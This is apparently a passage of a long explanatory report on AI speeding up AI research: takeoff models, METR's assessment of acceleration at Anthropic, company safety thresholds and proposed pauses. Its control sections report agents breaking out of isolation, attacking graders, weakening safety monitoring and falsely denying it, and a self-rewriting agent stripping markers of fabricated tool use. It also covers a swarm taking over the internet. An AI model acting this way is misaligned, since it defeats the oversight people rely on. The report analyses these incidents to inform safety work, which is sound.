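Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Some of the study's lead researchers disclose that they were already known as sceptics about imminent recursive self-improvement. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same ways, so the choice of model and harness is probably not the main reason for the failures.

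### What people still do

AI can now do much of the work on low-level code and small training experiments, and some of the work on training full products. In July 2026, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train Luna, a smaller model in the same family, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes the prompt as fairly underspecified, so Sol seems to have worked out many of the steps itself.

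This is the closest public example of a model building another model for release. But Luna is a smaller model in the same family as Sol, not its successor. In CoEvoBench, too, the trained model was much smaller than the one directing the training. OpenAI's 81-page safety and capability document covering Sol and Luna doesn't mention Sol's contribution, so outsiders have little to check.

doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) goes further into the training process. It describes an agent that examines a small network while it is still learning, diagnoses what it fails to learn, and changes the data, the loss, the update rule or the network's structure partway through. If this works on large models, agents could take over decisions that people now make before a run begins.

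People still choose most of the problems and decide what counts as success, which can take a lot of work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians and other experts use AlphaEvolve, the experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

Anthropic argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so it doesn't depend mainly on brilliant human ideas. The NanoGPT speedrun partly supports this. By METR's count, shallow and moderate ideas together account for a 21-fold speedup, out of a 31-fold total. However, many of the shallow ideas involved adopting a tool or technique that someone else had worked hard to invent.

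Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgment. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the model's suggestion in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But in another 127 cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

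## Could this lead to a sudden acceleration in AI capabilities?

If Claude could match researchers' best decisions as well as improve on their worst, AI could do nearly all the work of improving AI, and progress might speed up a great deal. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI would then go from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff would take between a few days and about a year. A slow one would take many years, which would give companies and governments time to learn from each generation of models before the next arrived. Researchers haven't agreed on a boundary between the two, and even a slow takeoff could be the fastest technological change in history.

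Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left out a premise about returns. Cunningham and colleagues state that premise as a condition that researchers can, in principle, check against data.

### When progress speeds itself up

Their model starts with algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which doubles when a new training method reaches the same capability with half the computation. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, so by that measure *A* rose about 700-fold.

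New progress depends on the number of researchers and on *A* itself. Past discoveries can make the next one easier, because researchers have better tools, or harder, because the easy ideas have already been found. The net effect is measured by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in yearly progress when *A* rises by 1% and the number of researchers stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.4, the yearly addition to *A* grows more slowly than *A*, so the growth rate of *A* falls. The growth rate rises only if the elasticity is above 1.

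Economists have found elasticities well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies, including a 2025 Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, that find the same for AI software unless other feedback adds to the effect.

AI supplies that other feedback. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models help find better algorithms. To get the strength of this loop, the economists multiply the elasticities of its two steps, and then add the direct effect of past algorithms:

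total = (progress to past algorithms) + (progress to capability) × (capability to algorithms)

Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. With invented values of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and progress gradually slows to a stop. If AI is more useful for research and the middle value rises to 0.9, the total is 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.12, and progress accelerates.

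But accelerating growth can still be fairly slow. Suppose *A* takes 12 months to double the first time, and the elasticities, the staff and the stock of chips never change. If the total elasticity is *E*, each doubling takes 2^(1 − *E*) times as long as the one before. The table gives the length of some doublings in months.

| Total elasticity | 1st | 2nd | 5th | 10th | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
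| 0.8 | 12 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 41.8 | 20.2 years |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
| 1.12 | 12 | 11.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.1 years |
| 2 | 12 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 2.0 years |

With a total of 1.12, *A* would in theory become infinite after about twelve and a half years. With a total of 2, it would do so after two years, and the tenth doubling would take 17 hours. So crossing the threshold of 1 isn't enough for a fast takeoff, which requires a total well above 1 or a first doubling much shorter than a year.

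In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) derives a similar threshold from a mathematical model that includes a delay, because a discovery can't help researchers until it has reached an AI model they use. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder. If this ratio is 1.5 and each new AI model takes six months to arrive, the extra progress from one improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the laboratory does. If each new AI model takes one month, the minimum doubling time is less than two months.

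Loops that edit only a harness have almost no such delay, though their frozen weights also give them the lowest ceiling.

Burtsev also points out that fast progress by itself is poor evidence of self-amplification. A laboratory can make fast progress because it has many people and chips, and a process that has just crossed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time.

### What self-rewriting systems add

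Results from self-rewriting systems are mainly evidence about the elasticity of progress to capability, which METR researchers call the most uncertain relationship in the model. The results show that this elasticity is above zero, at least on some tasks. In Prime Intellect's training contest, for example, stronger models got much closer to the human record from the same starting code.

These experiments do very little to establish the elasticity's value. In the *Hyperagents* experiments, the old improver typically gained nothing on the new task, so the evolved one's percentage advantage is infinite. In Weco's ignition test, the better research agent was no better as an improver than the agent it had beaten, which would put the elasticity at about zero. Neither number is suitable for the model, because each comes from at most a handful of tasks and neither study measured capability on a scale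 that other experiments share.

Applying the model also requires estimating the effect on a laboratory's whole research effort, and these loops cover only work that a machine can score. Suppose such work is a quarter of the total, and a stronger AI system doubles its output without helping elsewhere. Total progress then rises by 25% if the different kinds of work add up, but not at all if each kind is useless without the others.

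### Putting numbers into the model

Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough calibration. They rearrange the condition into three factors:

(return to research) × (research effort to capability) × (capability to algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines people, computing power for experiments and AI labour. The economists assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The last factor is about 6.5 on that scale, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds roughly seven points.

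The remaining factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, they would have become more than nine times as productive.

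The economists conclude that AI progress was probably not accelerating in a self-sustaining way over that period. They also think the effect is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average, so the most recent points may be worth more.

This calibration is a reasonable first attempt, but its conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. The paper lists several published estimates of that rate, and the calibration uses only one. The next table repeats the calculation with others, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

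| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The tenfold estimate, which Epoch AI's Anson Ho published in February 2026, lowers the requirement to below 9% and reverses the conclusion. But research effort may be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research and raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

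The 9% is probably too high. It is based on staff estimates that the economists themselves consider inflated, and it counts a gain in human productivity as an equal gain in total research effort, though people are only one input.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way to estimate this factor without a staff survey. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number for how much a smarter AI is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Work from 2023 implies that this number is between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, a laboratory would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the entire budget would fall just short. This method makes self-sustaining acceleration look further away than the survey does, but the 2023 estimates are old and no laboratory has published its spending share.

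Better data may be coming. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how much AI research AI performs and how companies divide their computing power, which would help fill two of the biggest gaps in the data.

### Computing power, data and judgment

Elasticities can also fall as progress continues, because some necessary input runs short. The most obvious example is computing power for experiments, since adding more AI researchers produces more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on. By one estimate, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

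How much AI labour could speed up progress depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. If a hundredfold increase in either labour or experiments alone would multiply progress by 10, cheap AI labour would be very useful. But if testing each idea takes a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour achieves nothing once all the available chips are in use.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to tell these cases apart using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. Whitfill also worked on the elasticity model. In a METR note about it, he and Tom Cunningham write that the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks isn't "overwhelming". They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

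Some algorithms are useful only at large scale, so a shortage of chips for training could hold back even a laboratory with brilliant ideas. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, in which *T* is training compute:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. Real algorithms are less extreme than this example, but the economists cite good evidence from 2025 that past progress helped large training runs more than small ones.

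Researchers also disagree about the role of data. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress comes from improvements in data, including better filtering of text and more spending on examples for post-training. A company can filter a given collection of text thoroughly only once. But AI systems could help make new training environments, and a 2024 study found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data.

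Human judgment could limit progress if AI remains weak at choosing research directions. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI speeds up only some parts of the work, with progress accelerating until the other parts hold it back. Such a spurt could still increase AI capabilities greatly before it ended.

Money can relieve some of these shortages. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, data and experiments. The world's AI computing capacity already grows about 3.3-fold a year. This feedback loop is slower than the software one because it requires building factories and power stations.

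A bottleneck in one company may also matter less if discoveries spread. Suppose that in Burtsev's model, two laboratories each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, so neither would accelerate alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries, the combined ratio is 1.1, and together they pass the threshold. Most measurements of self-improvement cover only one company or program, so they could miss this effect.

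### Faster at what?

The ECI measures capability as a single number, but AI could become much better at AI research without improving much at anything else. The feedback loop requires only the skills that help find better algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call "narrow" capabilities, as distinct from the "broad" capabilities that affect the wider economy.

Broad capability may depend less and less on algorithms as they improve, perhaps because it needs data that no algorithm can supply. If the earlier total of 1.12 describes narrow capability, and the link between algorithms and broad capability weakens by 0.2% for every 1% rise in *A*, the total for broad capability is 1.12 − 0.2 = 0.92. Progress in algorithms would then accelerate while progress in broad capability slowed down.

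The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, in fields where a machine can check the answer, such as software, games and mathematics. Self-rewriting systems also work best in these fields. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated from about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

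AI has had little effect on ordinary businesses so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Surveys like this can't show whether AI research is accelerating, because research can speed up without a matching change in other businesses. But they make it less plausible that faster progress on benchmarks would immediately transform the economy.

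Acceleration in one narrow area could spread to others. For example, an AI that only optimises training could discover a method that lets models learn new skills from very few examples while in use, which would help in almost every field.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the acceleration inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

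METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on that index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The benchmarks also have fewer and fewer questions that are hard for new models.

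The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to maintain, but outsiders can't test them, so this part of the case depends on trusting Anthropic's data and METR's reading of it.

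METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, though it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers at the company told METR they had seen "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

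Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which the elasticity model needs. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to avoid helping other developers. METR also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

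The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong. The factor of two is less certain, and the 80% is a judgment that outsiders can't check.

Even if both figures are right, they don't establish self-sustaining acceleration, which would mean that progress kept speeding up with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips. Neither has been fixed at Anthropic. Suppose a new coding agent doubles everyone's research output and then never improves. Progress would jump to a higher rate, then gradually fall back towards the old one as the easy ideas ran out. A single year of faster progress would look much the same whether it came from a one-time boost like this or from self-sustaining acceleration.

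### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic has set a threshold for this kind of acceleration in its safety policy. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines the threshold as progress twice as fast as before AI helped. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but it was less confident of this than it had been previously.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the report stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The confidential version gave a central estimate just below two. It called a higher figure plausible, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential version. The public wording was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative.

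In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR had been much more critical of an earlier risk report. In a May 2026 review, METR wrote that Anthropic's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. In a METR trial published in 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower. The fourfold gain in the elasticity calibration comes from a similar survey, so the same criticism applies.

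Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it has its own problems. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that the eightfold rise in merged code per Anthropic engineer implies that researchers are more than twice as productive. If writing code used to take half of a researcher's time, and every line still needed the same amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either that AI has also sped up the other work or that engineers now write a lot of code they once wouldn't have bothered with. One reply to Kwa favours the second explanation, suggesting that teams may test many more ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his argument.

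### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) reasons in the opposite direction, starting from the doubled rate of progress to estimate how much faster researchers must be working to produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows a range of two to three times for this algorithmic speedup. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times.

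The required gain also has to keep growing, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If algorithms improve at the same rate as research effort, as in the elasticity calibration, then going from threefold to ninefold progress a year requires effort to grow ninefold a year too. New staff and chips provide about threefold growth, so AI has to supply another threefold increase every year to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that, overall, researchers now get about ten times as much done, and Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

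If that is right, the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues may already be out of date. A rise from four times to twelve would meet the 15% requirement if the newer models were no more than about seven ECI points better. But this compares two sets of self-reports, and the agreement between Cotra's ten and the staff's twelve is less reassuring than it seems, because the gain in labour needed for a given speedup depends on how labour and experiments are weighted. A speedup of 2.5 times would require only a fourfold gain in labour if labour counted for two thirds of research and experiments for one third, but a gain of about 16 times if those weights were reversed.

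The more experiments limit progress, the larger the hidden gain in labour must have been, but also the less another gain of the same size would achieve. If labour and experiments have equal weight, as Cotra assumes, making researchers ten times faster again would speed up the search for algorithms only about threefold. That would still be a large speedup, though ideas getting harder to find would reduce it.

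### Forecasts

Cotra thinks the METR findings, taken at face value, suggest that very advanced AI will arrive much sooner than most outside researchers had projected. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz reads the findings similarly, but adds that the estimate could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, and laboratories could choose or be forced to stop. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

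These extrapolations assume the trend will extend to the work agents currently do worst, such as noticing that a research direction has failed. But that assumption isn't reason enough to dismiss them, because forecasts of slower progress have a poor recent record. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either.

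In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of recursive self-improvement in the strong sense, but it doesn't cover how fast capabilities would then improve, since such an AI could still need a year to build each successor.

Other forecasters were more cautious about speed in 2025. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, asked experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that growth in effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups answered more than a year before the Anthropic assessment, and they might well give higher figures now. The assessment doesn't show that they were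 wrong, because a doubling of benchmark progress at one company is a different measure from a tripling of growth in effective compute.

The main argument for a more gradual takeoff is that a sudden one would require overcoming several limits at once. Burtsev's model allows a period of strong self-amplification that ends when the remaining discoveries become too hard, though a new scientific approach might then start another. Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the elasticity model, argues that the economy may not grow fast enough to keep paying for larger experiments. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI research still needs more chips every year, cancellations like these would slow it down even if the software could improve faster.

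## What would it mean for the control of capable systems?

If a shortage of chips kept AI progress gradual, people would have more time to deal with some of the dangers of self-improving systems. Other dangers don't depend on speed, and a loop that rewrites a coding agent overnight can already produce them on a small scale.

### Which risks need a fast takeoff

The main danger of a fast takeoff is that checks on new models fall behind. METR's team spent eleven weeks on its assessment at Anthropic. If a much more capable model arrived every six months, a similar assessment would be ready well before the next model. But if one arrived every five weeks, the assessment would describe a model two generations old by the time it was finished. Laws take even longer to produce. A fast takeoff could also put one company or country so far ahead that nobody else could restrain it, because a three-month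 lead might equal several years of progress at the ordinary pace.

People could lose control of AI systems gradually, even without a fast takeoff. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent but less understood. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of its tasks and each generation misbehaves 1.5 times as often as the last. After ten generations, the rate is nearly 6%. If each generation instead misbehaves a fifth less often than the last, the rate falls to about 0.01%. These rates are the same whether a generation takes a month or a year, but a year gives people much more time to notice the trend. Anthropic says it is least certain about this part of the future, and thinks models might also find safety methods that people have missed.

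Loops that leave the weights frozen raise some problems of their own, even if progress stays slow.

### A score that leaves out safety

A loop keeps edits that raise its score. Suppose a coding agent asks for confirmation before it deletes files, which adds 20 seconds to each task. Under SICA's formula, removing that step would raise the score as much as solving another 3.3% of the tasks. The loop would probably keep an edit that removed it, even though nobody had asked for that change.

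A safeguard can also disappear by accident. If the score doesn't depend on the safeguard and each retained edit has a 2% chance of breaking it, the chance that it still works after 50 retained edits is 36%.

Developers can respond by including safety tests in the score. This would protect the confirmation question, especially if failing a test disqualified a version. If failing only lowered the score, a large gain in speed could still outweigh the lost safeguard. But agents can game safety tests too. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) removed the markers that revealed fabricated tool use.

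Rare faults are also hard to catch. If an agent does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks, a 60-task test misses it 94% of the time. A developer needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At the DGM's testing costs, that would be roughly $17,500 per version, almost as much as the whole run. A developer could afford this for the one version it plans to release, but not for all 80. So a safety score works well against common faults that are easy to measure, but much less well against rare ones.

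Behaviour doesn't have to get worse, though, as the fall in reward hacking during the AIDE² run showed.

### More code than people can read

At Anthropic, human review hasn't kept up with the eightfold rise in merged code. If reading all of the code properly had taken a fifth of each working day in 2024, it would now take more than one and a half working days every day. Hope, the Ouroboros agent, averaged nearly seven accepted self-edits a day. One attentive person could probably follow that many, but nobody could follow a thousand agents working at that rate.

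Self-rewriting loops have an advantage over retraining for control, because they can store every version along with its parent, and harness edits are text that people can read and undo. Zhang and colleagues could inspect the DGM version with the perfect score on fabrication and find the code it had removed. Retraining leaves no comparable record, since it changes billions of numbers at once.

A record is useful only if somebody reads it, so supporters of these loops also rely on automated review. Suppose each of two reviewers catches a third of the bugs, roughly what Anthropic's Claude reviewer would have managed on past incidents. If their mistakes are independent, 44% of the bugs get past both, but if they miss the same bugs, 67% do. The higher figure is a real worry when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, because the agents Bobadilla-Suarez tested, which all came from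 one company, often failed on the same tasks.

People could read the edits that affect permissions, records and tests, and leave the rest to machines. This seems like the best use of their limited attention, but there could still be a harmful edit in code that looks unrelated to any of them.

### Tests that go out of date

Companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but a new harness can change what the same weights can do, as it did for Claude Opus 4.8 on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If a new harness improved an agent's ability to break into computers as much, a model that passed its test in March could be dangerous by June without any retraining.

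Bobadilla-Suarez argues that current safety frameworks leave this gap open. Companies test their models in good harnesses, but they schedule repeat tests around training, so nobody examines a harness that is rewritten between tests.

The natural fix is to retest the whole system when the harness changes, but a full test after every edit would be impractical for an agent that edits itself several times a day. A developer could instead run a short test every day and repeat the full set whenever the score rose by more than a fixed amount. Some of these rises would be false alarms, because a harness can keep gaining new tools while each one helps less, but a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary test.

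Deciding who should do the testing is harder. A company can retest its own products, but its customers build thousands of harnesses that it never sees. The company could leave a safety margin, for example by treating a model as dangerous once it scores within 20 points of the dangerous level with the best known harness. But nobody knows how much a better harness could add to the score, so the size of the margin would be a guess.

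### Small budgets

Some rules apply only to models trained with a lot of computing power. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A loop that edits only a harness does no training, so it adds nothing to that total, however much the agent improves. These loops are also cheap, at $22,000 for the DGM's run and about $8 for one of ELITE's.

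On the other hand, each of these loops calls a foundation model that cost far more to train, and a compute rule can cover that model's developer. If customers reach the model through the developer's service, the developer can watch for dangerous use and cut it off. That doesn't work for models with openly published weights, which anyone can run in private. The Mendel Gödel Machine evolved its harness on such a model. Compute thresholds are still useful for identifying the models that make powerful loops possible, but they need a second rule covering what the complete system can do.

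Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement that would go further. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous AI research as well as the scale of training. A limit on research could cover small loops, but inspectors would have trouble enforcing it because a harness loop looks much like ordinary paid use of a model.

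### Agents that went after the scorer

Most of these remedies require a test or monitor that the agent can't alter. Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 suggest that this is hard to arrange.

In July, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation was scored. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that they also tried to break into the grader. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that they concealed their misbehaviour. OpenAI reported that five agents had also changed evaluation settings on its own research computers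 and retrieved private grading code.

In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These agents were carrying out assigned work, not rewriting their own code and passing the changes on to later versions. The incidents show that capable agents may tamper with the scorer when they can, but not that self-rewriting makes agents dangerous. In a self-rewriting loop, such tampering would do more lasting damage, because the loop would keep a version that gave itself the top score, and later versions would inherit the code that did it.

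Developers therefore can't rely on telling the agent to leave the scorer alone, or on isolation they haven't tested. They can run the scoring code and the monitoring on separate machines, under accounts the agent can't use, and keep a second record of the results elsewhere. The separation can't be complete, because the agent's work has to reach the grader.

Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei also says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. The timeline is a personal judgment about how fast capabilities will grow, so the uncertainty about takeoff speed applies to it too.

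### Loops that work on safety

The same automation can also make models safer. In August 2026, Anthropic's automated researchers reduced ten measurable failures in small models. This is possible because a test can measure how often a model deceives or flatters its user, just as it can measure how many programming tasks a model solves. OpenAI has said that recursive self-improvement (RSI) could help align models with human values, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

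Much of safety research has no simple score to optimize. Somebody has to decide which ideas are worth pursuing, and models are still poor at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about five points, so even the best model wasn't far above chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

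If this continues, automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research. For example, if AI could instantly do 80% of capabilities research but only 40% of safety research, capabilities research would go five times as fast and safety research only about 1.7 times as fast. These percentages are invented, and a company could partly correct the imbalance by moving its people to safety work. But the automated researchers' success on ten well-defined faults is not a good reason to expect safety research to keep up by itself.

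Amodei thinks people could use an extra year or two to greatly reduce the risk. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study the risks of that year's models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those faults directly.

### Company thresholds

The leading companies have written self-improvement into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two levels for it. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much, compared with 2024, as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate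 safeguards.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its 2025 versions, also has two levels. A model reaches the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Anthropic sets its threshold at AI progress twice as fast as it was before AI helped.

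These thresholds measure the effect on a company's research, so an agent doesn't cross any of them just by rewriting its own harness. That seems right, because the gains from such loops have been modest. But a speedup can be measured only after it has happened. If OpenAI waited for three months of fivefold progress, it would already have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate. The measurements are also imprecise. METR's plausible range for Anthropic's speedup, from 1.3 to 3 times, includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold.

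A threshold for automation could give an earlier warning, but companies would have to agree on what counts as automated. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, by which it meant that Claude could do most of a given task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Whether that supervision amounts to control depends on how much of the work people check.

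### A slowdown that others can verify

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow or pause its own development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

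Verification is the hardest part of an agreed pause. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly carried on could take the lead. Countries have built ways to verify arms treaties, but Anthropic notes that this took decades. One company could easily pause alone, but that would mostly change which company was in front. Martin compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage.

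In a September essay, Amodei proposed a plan to make a slowdown easier to trust. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay's general direction within nine hours of its publication.

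Competition with China limits how much time a slowdown could buy. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed in half, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The Chinese companies catch up after 16 months, by which time the Americans have made eight months of progress. The slowdown has delayed the frontier by eight months, the length of the original lead. Amodei accepts this limit, which is why the plan eventually depends on an agreement with China.

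In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This sounds quite different from Anthropic's June proposal, though that was for a temporary pause that others would join. Amodei now wants laws that set a speed limit to prevent full RSI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it.

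### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

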